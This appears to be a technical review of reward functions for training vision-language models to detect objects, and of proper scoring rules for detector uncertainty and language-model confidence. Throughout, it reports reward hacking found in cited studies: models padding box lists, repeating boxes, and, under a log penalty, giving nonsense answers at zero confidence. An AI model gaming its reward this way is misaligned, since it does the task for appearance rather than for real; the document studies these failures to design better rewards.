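| AP at an IoU of 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.46 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.68 |
| mAP with a count penalty | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.01 |

Shen and colleagues found that training a model with mAP as the reward lowered its mAP on the full test set. The model's answers grew longer during training, especially without the term that keeps a model close to its starting point. The researchers traced the problem to the official COCO evaluation code, which skips any category that has no true object in the image. Because the reward scored one image at a time, it did not penalize boxes for absent categories, and the model earned the most reward by outputting boxes for everything the prompt mentioned. Every category occurs somewhere in the full test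 set, so the same boxes count as false positives there.

Skipped categories don't fully explain an answer shown by Shen and colleagues, which repeats the same boxes many times, including boxes around objects that are in the image. These repeats arise because a repeat that comes after the last hit in its category doesn't lower AP, even if the program skips no categories.

The test penalizes padding a list with extra boxes. The test program pools the boxes from all images, and Shen and colleagues gave every box a confidence of 1, so false boxes from one image are mixed with correct boxes from other images. AP at a given IoU threshold is then roughly precision times recall, and padding lowers precision.

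Their remedy was to multiply the reward by

s = min(1, true number of boxes / predicted number of boxes).

Predicting six boxes for three objects therefore halves the reward. With this change, the scores rose well above those of the original model and above those of supervised training on the same data (18.5 on the COCO subset and 26.50 on OVDEval). The model also began to work out in its written reasoning which objects were present before drawing any boxes.

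The penalty wasn't enough by itself. When Shen and colleagues trained on COCO photographs instead, the model scored 12.6 on the COCO subset, lower than the original model. They suspect that one-word categories such as "car" give the model too little to reason about.

### When a doubtful box is worth adding

To see what behavior these rewards encourage in an uncertain model, suppose an image certainly contains one object and contains a second of the same class with probability q. The model can place each box exactly, and it lists the doubtful one last. The table also includes F1, which for a list of boxes equals 2 × hits / (boxes listed + true objects).

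| Reward | Expected reward, certain box only | Expected reward, both boxes | Add the doubtful box when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 1 − q/2 | 1 | q > 0 |
| AP with the count penalty | 1 − q/2 | 1/2 + q/2 | q > 1/2 |
| F1 | 1 − q/3 | 2/3 + q/3 | q > 1/2 |

Under plain AP, leaving the box out loses half a point if the object is there, and adding it after the real hit never lowers the score, so the model should list every possible box. If the doubtful box came first and turned out to be false, precision at the real hit would be only 1/2, and the threshold for adding the box would be 1/2 under plain AP too. With the count penalty, a false box and a missed object each lower the score by half a point, so the model should add the box when the object is more likely than not to exist. The same threshold applies under F1, where each error lowers the score by one third.

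The threshold of 1/2 is specific to this example, in which the rest of the list is certain. Now suppose there is exactly one object, a person hidden behind one of two trees, with probability 0.6 for one tree and 0.4 for the other.

| Reward | Likelier tree only | Both trees |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AP with the count penalty | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Under F1, adding a second box with probability 0.4 to a first with probability 0.6 raises the expected score. F1 is the Dice score applied to lists, so when the true number of objects is fixed, the threshold for including a box is again half the best attainable expected score. Here, the second box is worth adding if its probability is above 0.3, half that of the first. The threshold falls as the best attainable score falls. If exactly one of ten equally likely boxes contains a tree, the best list under F1 includes all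 ten, even though nine are sure to be false, and its expected score is 0.18.

With the count penalty, the best list has one box however many trees there are. With ten trees, that box has a 90% chance of being wrong. Once a list is as long as the true count, adding a less likely box only lowers its expected reward. The penalty therefore pushes the length of the list towards the likely number of objects, whether or not the model knows where they are.

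The probability above which an object is worth listing also depends on the mix of classes, because mAP gives each class the same weight. Suppose ten people are certainly in the image and there may be a dog. Missing the dog would halve mAP, while a false dog would multiply the reward by 10/11, so the dog is worth listing at any probability above 15%. If the dog is also certain and the doubt is about an eleventh person, missing that person lowers the reward by only 1/22 and a false box lowers it by 1/12, so the threshold rises to 65%. A developer who adds the count penalty to discourage guessing therefore gets a threshold that varies from object to object.

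### How rewards match boxes to objects

Many later rewards drop AP and pair boxes with objects directly, although *Youtu-VL* (2026) still lists mAP as its detection reward. These rewards differ in how many boxes can count for one object and in what they divide by. They give the following thresholds for the first example above, which has one certain and one doubtful object.

| Rule | Effect of repeating a correct box | Add the doubtful box when |
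|---|---|---|
| Best box for each object, divided by true count | None | q > 0 |
| One-to-one pairs, divided by true count | None | q > 0 |
| One-to-one pairs, divided by the larger count | Lowers the reward | q > 1/2 |
| F1 from the best box for each object | Lowers the reward | q > 1/2 |
| One-to-one pairs, minus the count error divided by predicted count | Lowers the reward | q > 1/3 |
| Minus misses, minus 0.3 × false boxes | Lowers the reward | q > 0.23 |

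The simplest rule finds the predicted box with the highest IoU for each true object and averages these values. Extra boxes never lower the score. For the ship in fog, a model could guarantee a full point by listing both the 60-pixel box and the 100-pixel box, while the best single box earns 0.84. In a sense that list is more honest than one box, because it contains both possibilities. But the model would get the same score for listing those two boxes plus a thousand others.

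*An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticises this rule because five nearly identical boxes around one object would all count as good. Its model answers questions about documents and, while reasoning, boxes the passages it relies on. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, pairs predicted boxes with true boxes one to one so that the total score is as high as possible. The box reward is the share of pairs whose IoU exceeds 0.5, minus a penalty equal to the difference between the predicted and true box counts divided by the predicted count. This reward makes up 20% of the total, and the correctness of the answer makes up the other 80%.

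They also trained the model without the count term.

| Training | Box IoU on TRIG | Box IoU on BBox-DocVQA | Correct answers on BBox-DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.94 | 48.26 | 69.01% |
| Full reward | 46.42 | 51.16 | 75.97% |
| Without the count term | 10.50 | 72.03 | 34.57% |

The two box scores moved in opposite directions because TRIG compares all predicted boxes with all true ones and so penalises surplus boxes, while BBox-DocVQA measures only recall. A developer who looked only at the recall score would have picked the worst of the three models. Correct answers dropped even though the answer carried four times as much weight as the boxes. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the length of the lists, since the model sometimes listed boxes until it had no room for a final answer.

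*Perception-R1* (2025) and *VisionReasoner* (2025) already used one-to-one matching. It prevents a repeated box from adding to the reward, but whether the repeat lowers the total reward depends on the rest of the formula. The run without the count term collapsed even though it used one-to-one matching.

*MedMO* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for medical images with a reward that has the same gap. The reward pairs predicted and true boxes one to one, scores each pair on distance and generalized IoU, and divides the total by the number of true boxes. The formula has terms for false and missed boxes, but both have a default weight of zero. A missed lesion still lowers the reward because it adds nothing to the total, but a false box carries no penalty. Boxes that miss the lesion entirely can also score well. If the reward takes the image to be 1,000 pixels on each side, a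 100-pixel box that lies 200 pixels to the side of a 100-pixel lesion still scores 0.63 out of 1. A model that maximised this part of the reward would scatter boxes over the scan, because the pairing keeps only the best ones.

There is no sign that *MedMO* went that far, and its reward also penalizes overlong answers. Reinforcement learning raised its IoU from 8.8% to 13.3% on chest X-rays, but by only 0.4 points each on CT lesions and bacteria. These averages don't show how many false boxes came with the improvement, which a radiologist would want to know.

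Dividing by the larger of the two counts closes the gap without a separate penalty. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this after one-to-one matching, so one denominator accounts for both missed and surplus objects. The result resembles AP with the count penalty. In the two-tree example, the second box would again lower the expected reward.

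Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, use F1 for their model Rex-Omni. For each true box they take the highest IoU among the predicted boxes, counting zero if the class is wrong. If these values add up to S, with m boxes predicted and n true, then

precision = S/m, recall = S/n, F1 = 2S/(m + n).

Repeats lower the reward because they increase m, but the formula lets one predicted box count for two objects. If two people's boxes have an IoU of 0.8 with each other, a single box around one of them gives S = 1.8 and an F1 of 2 × 1.8/3 = 1.2, while two perfect boxes give only 1. The reward is therefore higher for merging two objects of the same class whenever their IoU is above 0.5. Such overlap is rare in most photographs but less so in crowds. One-to-one matching would prevent the double counting.

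The reward removed most of the repetition. Jiang and colleagues first trained the model on 22 million annotated images, then used 66,000 examples for reinforcement learning. On VisDrone, a set of crowded aerial images, they deleted long runs of repeated boxes from the answers. This removed 15.3% of the supervised model's boxes, but only 0.1% of the boxes from the model trained with reinforcement learning. The deletion raised the supervised model's F1 score from 55.6 to 62.3, slightly above the final model's 62.1 after the same deletion, so nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning on these images came from not repeating boxes. On COCO, reinforcement learning raised precision from 70.1% to 76.3%, but recall only from 66.4% to 68.1%.

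The same training also reduced a second error, in which the model drew a single box around nearly the whole image. On a set of very dense scenes, such boxes made up 20.5% of the supervised model's predictions, compared with 3.5% after reinforcement learning. Where both versions found the same objects, their boxes fitted almost equally well. F1-style rewards remain popular. For example, *EmbodiedMind* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that combines F1 and IoU for two- and three-dimensional boxes.

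Comparisons between published models provide little evidence about which rule is best, because the models can also differ in training data. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Artemis*, tested several models on COCO. The model of Shen and colleagues reached an mAP of 21.6, *Perception-R1* 31.9 and *Artemis* 31.0. *Artemis* had the highest recall of the three, at 46.6% against 41.2% for *Perception-R1*. Its reward matches the boxes in the model's reasoning to true objects one to one, but it was also trained on COCO images, while Shen and colleagues trained their best model on a different dataset.

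### A fixed price for each mistake

All the thresholds above 0 discussed so far shift with the rest of the image. Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon Perception-HD*, use a reward whose threshold stays put. They pair boxes one to one, accept pairs with an IoU above 0.5, and compute

R = −(misses + 0.3 × false boxes).

Suppose the reward subtracts 1 for each missed object and 0.3 for each false box. Listing a box with probability q of matching an otherwise unmatched object prevents q misses on average and adds 0.3(1 − q) in expected penalties. This raises the expected reward when q is above 0.3/1.3, or about 23%, whatever else is in the image. To set the threshold at t, the weight on false boxes should be t/(1 − t), so a weight of 1 gives a threshold of 50% and a weight of 1/9 gives 10%. The reward that scores each pixel of a mask separately has the same design.

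They chose the low weight because their model tended to stop too early in scenes with hundreds of objects, and heavier penalties for false boxes worked less well. They also tried F1 and a score that weights each hit by its IoU, but neither gave consistent improvements. With 2,500 dense training images, the model learned to handle scenes of up to about 500 objects and almost stopped repeating itself, so it no longer needed the usual step of deleting overlapping boxes. It scored an F1 of 73.9 on a benchmark of very dense scenes, compared with 37.4 for Rex-Omni, which has five times as many parameters. That gap reflects different training data as well as different rewards.

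Some developers reward the count separately. *FishDetector-R1* (2025) gives 1 point if the stated number of fish is exactly right and subtracts 1 otherwise. Like any exact-match reward, this encourages the model to state the most likely number. If 8 fish is the most likely count at 30% and the other 70% is spread over 9 to 14, stating 8 earns the highest expected reward, even though there are probably more than 8 fish.

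### Images with no objects

When an image contains no target objects, recall requires dividing by zero, and AP and F1 have no natural value. The developer has to choose one, and this choice determines how readily the model reports an object that may not exist.

Suppose an object is present with probability p and the model knows where its box would go. Let the reward be h for a correct box, c for a miss, a for correctly reporting nothing and b for a false alarm. Reporting the box is better when

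p > (a − b) / (a − b + h − c).

*Where, What, Why, and Importance* (2026) trains a model to find defects in AI-generated pictures. Its box reward gives 0.3 for correctly reporting no defects, −0.3 for a false alarm and −0.8 for missing every defect. If a perfect box earns 1 point, reporting one has the higher expected reward when the probability of a defect is above 0.6/(0.6 + 1.8) = 25%. If the box would score an average of only 0.5 when there is a defect, this threshold rises to 32%.

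Deria and colleagues give 0.5 on every image without true boxes, whatever the model reports, so a and b are equal and the threshold is zero. The model has no reason to keep its list empty on a healthy scan, since eight sampled answers with anything from no boxes to twenty would all get the same box reward. On a scan that might contain a lesion, reporting a box can only help. This setting needs changing more than any other described here, because false alarms on healthy patients are a main harm of medical screening. Giving 1 for an empty list and 0 for any other would raise the threshold to 50% for a box that is sure to fit.

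*VD-DeepStack* (2026), which detects anomalies in images, has the model give a yes-or-no verdict before the boxes. One part of its reward checks the verdict. Another requires at least one box, anywhere in the image, if the image is anomalous, and no boxes if it is normal. Taken alone, these two parts make "yes" the better verdict when p is above one half.

The reward of Chaybouti and colleagues needs no special case for images without the object, because an empty list scores 0 on them and each false box subtracts 0.3. Even so, they ran reinforcement learning only on images that contained the object. Their model begins each answer with a marker for "found" or "not found", which on these images was always "found". Ordinary training would have reinforced that marker at every step until the model lost its ability to recognise that an object was absent, so they excluded the marker from the updates.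 The model still became slightly better at judging whether the object was there.

### The limits of a count penalty

The count penalty lowers the reward for reporting absent categories or repeating boxes, as Shen and colleagues intended, and the model trained with it did better on both tests. They note that the penalty can make a model too cautious and so reduce its recall somewhat. In their runs, recall was ten points higher with the penalty, but the results from larger versions of the model were more consistent with their concern. After training with the penalty, the 32-billion-parameter version gained about 17 points of precision over the original but only one point of recall.

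A penalty for wrong boxes can be expected to make a model more cautious than is best for its test score. When every box has a confidence of 1 and AP is roughly precision times recall, an extra box raises the score if its probability of being correct is more than half the current precision. At a precision of 67%, that cutoff is about 34%. A penalty with a threshold near 50% would leave out boxes with probabilities between 34% and 50%, which would have improved the score.

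The larger limitation is that the penalty changes which boxes the model lists but not what a listed box means. A box with a probability of 51% looks the same as one that is certain, and the minimum probability for listing a box can be 15% for one object and 65% for another in similar scenes. The fixed penalty of Chaybouti and colleagues is more informative, because a reader who knows the reward also knows this minimum. But like a threshold for pixels, it doesn't control whether the list is complete. A list that leaves out ten faint objects, each with an independent 20% probability of being real, contains every object only 11% of the time.

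Jiang and colleagues avoid AP in their tests because language models often lack reliable confidences. Asking the model to write a confidence next to each box would not fix this if the reward were still AP, which uses confidences only to sort the boxes. For the same boxes in the same order, confidences of 0.99 and 0.98 earn the same reward as 0.60 and 0.05. Only a proper score for the probabilities themselves would reward honest probabilities.

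## Detectors that report a probability distribution

A detector can report a probability distribution over boxes instead of a single box, and the user can then compute whatever region the task needs. Suppose the detector reports an independent normal distribution for each edge of a ship, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. A box with every edge at its median has close to the highest expected IoU. To contain the whole ship with 90% probability, a box must extend past each edge with 97.4% probability, which puts each side 9.7 pixels further out than the median. The user can compute both boxes from the same report, so the reward function only has to make the detector report its distribution honestly.

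### The log score and the energy score

Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, compare two strictly proper scores for the four coordinates of a box. Both are penalties. The log score depends only on the density q that the detector gives to the recorded box z:

LogS(q, z) = −log q(z).

For a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, this equals, up to a constant,

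½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) + ½ log det Σ.

The left-hand term penalises errors relative to the stated spread, and the right-hand term penalises the spread itself. If an edge has a mean squared error of s², the expected penalty for stating a standard deviation of σ is s²/(2σ²) + log σ, which is lowest at σ = s.

The energy score uses distances instead of a density:

ES(Q, z) = E‖X − z‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

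where X and X′ are independent draws from the stated distribution Q. The subtracted term gives credit for spread. Suppose a detector gives the 100-pixel length of the ship in fog a probability of q and the 60-pixel length the rest. The penalty works out as 40q² if the ship is short and 40(1 − q)² if it is long. With a belief of 0.4 in the long ship, the expected penalty is lowest at q = 0.4.

The two scores have the same optimum but penalise departures from it very differently. The table shows the extra expected penalty when an edge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 pixel.

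| Stated standard deviation | Extra log score | Extra energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.2 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

The log score is much harsher on false certainty than on vagueness, and the energy score is the reverse.

### What training with each score did

Harakeh and Waslander gave three standard detectors an extra output for Σ and trained them on COCO with each score. The calibration error below measures the gap between the stated probabilities for box coordinates and the observed frequencies.

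| Detector | Calibration error, log | Calibration error, energy | mAP, log | mAP, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.051 | 0.007 | 37.1 | 40.0 |
| RetinaNet | 0.024 | 0.006 | 35.1 | 36.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.005 | 0.005 | 37.1 | 37.3 |

In theory, both scores lead to the true distribution if the detector can express it and has enough data. Harakeh and Waslander link the difference to the boxes that each detector learns from. DETR and RetinaNet also train on predictions that barely overlap the object. With the log score, these large errors were associated with wide distributions even for accurate boxes. Faster R-CNN trains mostly on closer boxes, and the two scores worked equally well for it.

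Suppose, for example, that nine errors in ten have a standard deviation of 1 pixel and the tenth has one of 10 pixels, but the detector can't distinguish them and must report a single normal distribution. Under the log score, the best standard deviation is 3.3 pixels, and the nominal 50% and 90% intervals have actual coverage of 89% and 94%. Under the energy score, the best standard deviation is 1.2 pixels, and the coverage is 54% and 87%. When the family of distributions is wrong, a strictly proper score no longer guarantees honest intervals, and their coverage depends on which score is used.

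The energy score also has weaknesses. Detectors trained with a third, improper loss predicted very narrow distributions and still got similar energy scores, although their log scores were much worse. Harakeh and Waslander therefore recommend evaluating with both scores. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) adds that the energy score can be insensitive to errors in how variables depend on one another. For example, if a ship's length is known but its position isn't, both ends shift together. A detector that treats the ends as independent gets an expected energy penalty only about 7% higher, although its prediction wrongly implies that the length is uncertain.

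Developers can also correct the spread after training. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which works on three-dimensional boxes, tests a correction that divides each predicted variance by a factor fitted on held-out data.

### PDQ and false certainty

Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Object Detection*, proposed a measure designed for detectors of this kind, probability-based detection quality (PDQ). The detector states a normal distribution for two opposite corners of each box and a probability for each class. A detection paired with an object earns

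√(Q_S × Q_L),

where Q_L is the probability given to the true class. The spatial quality Q_S is high when the detector gives the object's pixels a high probability and pixels outside its box a low one. PDQ adds up these values and divides by the number of hits, false boxes and misses.

PDQ isn't proper. Hold Q_S fixed and suppose the detector believes that an object is a car with a probability of 0.7 and a van with 0.3. If it states q for the car, its expected reward is proportional to

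0.7√q + 0.3√(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. The exaggeration is greater if the doubt is about whether the object exists. A false box then lowers PDQ by the same amount whatever its stated probability, so once the detector has listed the box, the best probability to state is 1.

Ammirato and Berg (2019) found this in practice in *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection*, which describes their second-place entry in a competition that used PDQ. They got the highest PDQ by dropping every box with a score below 0.5 and setting all the other scores to 1, and remarked that this seemed contrary to the spirit of the measure. They also gave every box a spread proportional to its size. Shrinking all the boxes by 10% then raised PDQ from 16.4 to 18.1 on a validation scene. These changes treat every remaining box by the same rule, however sure the detector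 was of it.

Harakeh and Waslander use a different example to argue that PDQ is improper. They compare a predicted box whose edges are all 15 pixels too far in with one whose edges are all 14 pixels too far out, with the same stated spread. The log and energy scores are better for the larger box, which is closer to the truth, but Q_S is higher for the smaller one (51.9% against 50.0%). This suggests that PDQ is improper but doesn't prove it, because two proper scores can also rank predictions differently on a single outcome. The calculation with the car and the van does prove it for PDQ as a whole.

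They also class mAP as improper. It does not depend on the stated spread, so a detector gets the same mAP whether it reports an edge's position to within 1 pixel or 100.

### Scoring the whole set of objects

A score for one box leaves out whether the object exists and how many others there are. *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* (Hess, Petersson and Svensson, 2022) treats the objects in an image as a random finite set, meaning a set whose size and members are both random. Each prediction has a probability r that its object exists and a density p over classes and boxes. It produces either no object, with probability 1 − r, or a single object y, with density r × p(y). The full report is the union of these predictions, treated as independent, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the density it assigns to the recorded set.

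Nothing in the annotations says which prediction belongs to which object, so the likelihood adds up all the possible assignments. For two predictions and one recorded object y,

f({y}) = r₁p₁(y)(1 − r₂) + (1 − r₁)r₂p₂(y).

With two predictions for one object, either prediction 1 accounts for the object and prediction 2 produces nothing, or the other way round. In one test image, DETR drew two boxes for the same person, a badly placed one with an existence probability of 0.96 and a well-placed one with 0.4. Suppose the density at the recorded box is 0.01 for the badly placed prediction and 1 for the other. The likelihoods of the two cases are then 0.96 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 and 0.04 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.016. They sum to 0.022, so the penalty is −log 0.022, or about 3.8. The less confident box contributes most of the likelihood. A single prediction with an existence probability of 0.98 and a density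 of 0.5 would have a penalty of 0.7, so one suitably wide prediction scores better than several narrow guesses.

The number of assignments grows faster than exponentially, so Hess and colleagues use only the 25 most likely ones. If an image has more objects than the report has predictions, the likelihood is zero and the penalty is infinite. They therefore turn all predictions with an existence probability below 0.1 into a Poisson process, which allows any number of objects. The penalty was still infinite for some detections by Faster R-CNN, so they had to exclude those.

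They then fine-tuned the detectors of Harakeh and Waslander on the set likelihood, without the Poisson part.

| Detector | Set penalty, energy-trained | Set penalty, set-trained | mAP, energy-trained | mAP, set-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 120.3 | 124.2 | 40.7 | 38.9 |
| RetinaNet | 127.7 | 121.0 | 36.2 | 36.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 140.5 | 117.8 | 37.3 | 32.6 |

The penalty from false boxes fell by about three quarters or more for each detector, but DETR's total penalty rose, possibly because the training loss was only an approximation. For stability, Hess and colleagues used the single best assignment and ignored the stated spread when choosing it.

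### Why fixed matching spoils a proper score

Harakeh and Waslander sorted the detections by IoU before scoring them. In the simplest version, a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 is a true positive, a box between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localisation error, and each group has its own average score. But a detector's report then affects which outcomes count towards each average. Suppose a ship is 40 pixels long with a probability of 0.6 and 100 pixels long otherwise. The honest distribution has a mean of 64 pixels, which gives an IoU above 0.5 with either ship, so it always counts as a true positive and has an average energy penalty of 14.4. A detector that states 40 pixels with certainty is a true positive only when the ship is 40 pixels long, so its average penalty in that group is zero and all its errors are counted in the localisation error group.

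The set likelihood doesn't have this loophole, because every recorded object counts toward the score whatever the detector reports. *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process* (2026) cites a general theorem by Brehmer and colleagues that the log density of a whole point pattern is a strictly proper score whenever that density exists.

That guarantee still depends on a family of distributions that can represent the belief. If a person is hidden behind one of two trees, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a detector that makes one prediction per tree does best with existence probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each probability is correct, but the model treats them as independent, which implies a 24% chance that nobody is there and a 24% chance that two people are. A single prediction with two peaks would represent the belief exactly, but a normal distribution has only one peak. *RiO-DETRv2*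 (2026) allows multiple peaks for individual edges by dividing the possible positions into bins and giving each bin a probability.

### Uncertain annotations

All these scores compare the report with one recorded box. In *Labels Are Not Perfect*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020) replace that box with a distribution. They work with LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. If the laser points cover only one corner of a car, cars of many lengths would fit them. The method keeps the annotator's box as the mean and infers the spread from the points. They use this distribution to evaluate detectors with a probabilistic version of IoU. They also use it to train a detector, which improved the detector's accuracy.

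Averaging the log score over the label's distribution keeps it proper, but that distribution becomes the target, so a developer can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose annotators place an edge with a standard deviation of 3 pixels around its true position. A detector trained on single recorded boxes already learns that spread. If the developer also samples training boxes around each recorded box with the same standard deviation, the detector learns a standard deviation of 4.2 pixels.

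A different mistake appears in Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection*. Their detector also outputs a covariance matrix, but the loss compares it with a distribution whose standard deviations are half the object's width and half its height. This term is smallest when the predicted spread matches the object's size, so it would train the detector to report more uncertainty about a large truck with sharp edges than about a small, blurred bicycle.

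### Probabilities for empty space

Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, extend the likelihood approach to a question that matters to a self-driving car, whether a patch of road is free. Their network outputs an intensity λ, the expected number of object centres per unit of area, and a distribution for the size and class of an object at each position. The training loss is

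∫ λ(x) dx − Σ log λ(x_i) − Σ log p(size and class of object i),

where x_i is the centre of object i. It needs no matching, because it evaluates the network's output at each recorded centre. The probability that a region A contains no centre is exp(−∫_A λ).

Multiplying a segmentation model's pixel probabilities gives a poor estimate of the probability that a region is clear. If each of a region's 1,000 pixels has a 99.9% probability of being road, the region gets only a 37% probability of being clear. On street scenes, Riedlinger and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.22 for such a model and 0.003 for their own. But their model predicted whether a region contained an object's centre, and a region can lie across the side of a bus without containing the bus's centre. Even with 50 objects in a two-megapixel image, fewer than 3% of random 1,000-pixel regions contain a centre, so a constant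 forecast would also be well calibrated. When the test was whether any object's box overlapped the region, their model's error rose to 0.08. Its mAP was 49% to 55%, depending on the network, compared with 59% for Faster R-CNN.

The Poisson assumption also has a drawback. If it is certain that a region contains exactly one car, the best total intensity there is 1, which implies a 37% probability, exp(−1), that the region is empty. The form of prediction that Hess and colleagues use could assign 0% to an empty region.

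### Models that write boxes as text

A vision-language model assigns a probability to each string of digits it could write, which gives it a distribution over boxes. It has no output for a covariance matrix, and writing one would take ten more numbers per box. Ordinary supervised training minimises the negative log probability of the recorded boxes, which is the log score. Reinforcement learning with an IoU reward then shifts the distribution towards a single best box. Plain expected IoU, one of the baselines in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), would have the same effect, even though the localiser in that paper has an explicit probability for every possible box.

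*SpatialCORE* (2026) brings uncertainty into the reward by weighting each box's contribution with a confidence computed from the spread of the model's probabilities over coordinate digits. The resulting reward isn't a proper score, because a weighted sum of overlaps would reward certainty on every box that overlaps its object at all, and a weighted average would reward certainty on the best box alone.

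The energy score is easier to apply to such models because it needs only samples. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses it for this reason to train a language model with continuous outputs, and *ESP* (2026) does the same for robot actions. For the ship in fog, suppose five of eight sampled boxes are 60 pixels long and three are 100. The expected penalty is about 8.3, compared with 16 if all eight are 60. Unlike the log score, which a single bad miss can make infinite, this penalty can't exceed the largest distance between two boxes that fit in the image.

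*A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) warns that some estimates of the energy score have a bias that depends on the number of samples. The bias arises when the average distance between samples includes each sample's zero distance to itself, which gives too little credit for spread, especially when there are few samples. With two samples per photograph, the best share of 100-pixel boxes would fall from 40% to 30%. Averaging only over pairs of different samples removes the bias.

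The score is also for the whole group of samples, while GRPO needs a reward for each answer. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) solves this for single numbers by rewarding each answer according to how much worse the group's score would be without it. The same method could train a model to sample boxes whose spread reflects its uncertainty, but a user who asks for only one box would not see that spread.

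## Language models that list several answers

A language model can also state its uncertainty directly, by writing a probability beside each answer it gives. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model answers a question and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

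R = y − (q − y)².

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward simplifies to

E[R] = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence is therefore q = p, whatever the answer. This honest confidence gives an expected reward of p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove these two results as the two parts of their theorem. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, honest confidences give expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Raising the first confidence to 0.9 would lower that answer's expected reward to 0.27.

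They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. The model trained with RLCR had an accuracy of 62.1% on HotpotQA, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. This expected calibration error was 0.37 with the correctness reward and 0.03 with RLCR. On mathematics problems, the errors were 0.26 and 0.10, respectively.

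The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. On six datasets the models had not trained on, the error averaged 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.21 with RLCR. Prompting the model trained with the correctness reward to analyse its own uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward, lowering its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Why the penalty must be bounded

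The reward for a correct answer is essential. When Damani and colleagues removed it and kept only the squared error, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and accuracy fell to zero. HyperClick similarly learned to miss its targets.

Even with that reward in place, some proper penalties still make a wrong answer attractive. Let S(q, 1) be the penalty for a correct answer and S(q, 0) the penalty for a wrong one. For a model that states honest confidences, raising the probability of being correct changes the expected reward at a rate of

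1 − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

This must never be negative, so the difference in brackets must not exceed the one point awarded for a correct answer. For the squared error, the difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. For the log penalty, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The table shows the expected reward for an honest confidence.

| Probability of being correct | Squared error | Log penalty |
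|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.19 |

With the log penalty, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being correct earns a higher expected reward by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this incentive exists whenever the best answer's probability is below about 65%. Doubling the squared error creates the same incentive when that probability is below 50%.

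Damani and colleagues observed this in a toy task. The model received up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the log penalty, it almost always gave an invalid answer at confidence 0, so its accuracy was zero, while the squared-error version reached 34.4%. On HotpotQA, however, the log version still answered 59.5% of questions correctly, and they concluded that the problem might not arise on many real datasets.

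Tan and colleagues found that it does arise on some. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
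| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative loss was greatest on the hard questions, where honest attempts earn the least reward. On the complete HotpotQA questions, this model was correct about two thirds of the time, and the log penalty lowered that rate by only one percentage point. A developer who tested the log penalty only on questions the model usually gets right could miss the fault. Scaling the log penalty down removed the effect in the paper's tests. But with the chosen weight, a nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0 still has a higher expected reward than a genuine attempt whose chance of success is below about 1.3%. Keeping the stated confidence between 1/203 and 202/203 would remove that advantage.

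### Scoring confidence in a fixed answer

A log penalty is safe if the model can't change the answer to improve its score. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model answer first, then treat the answer as part of the question and train only the confidence q that follows. The reward is log q if the answer is correct and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. They keep q slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the penalty stays finite.

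On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. On questions with many correct answers, such as all the films by one director, training a confidence for each answer in the list reduced the error from 0.532 to 0.082. But this reward does not train the model to find better answers or to complete the list.

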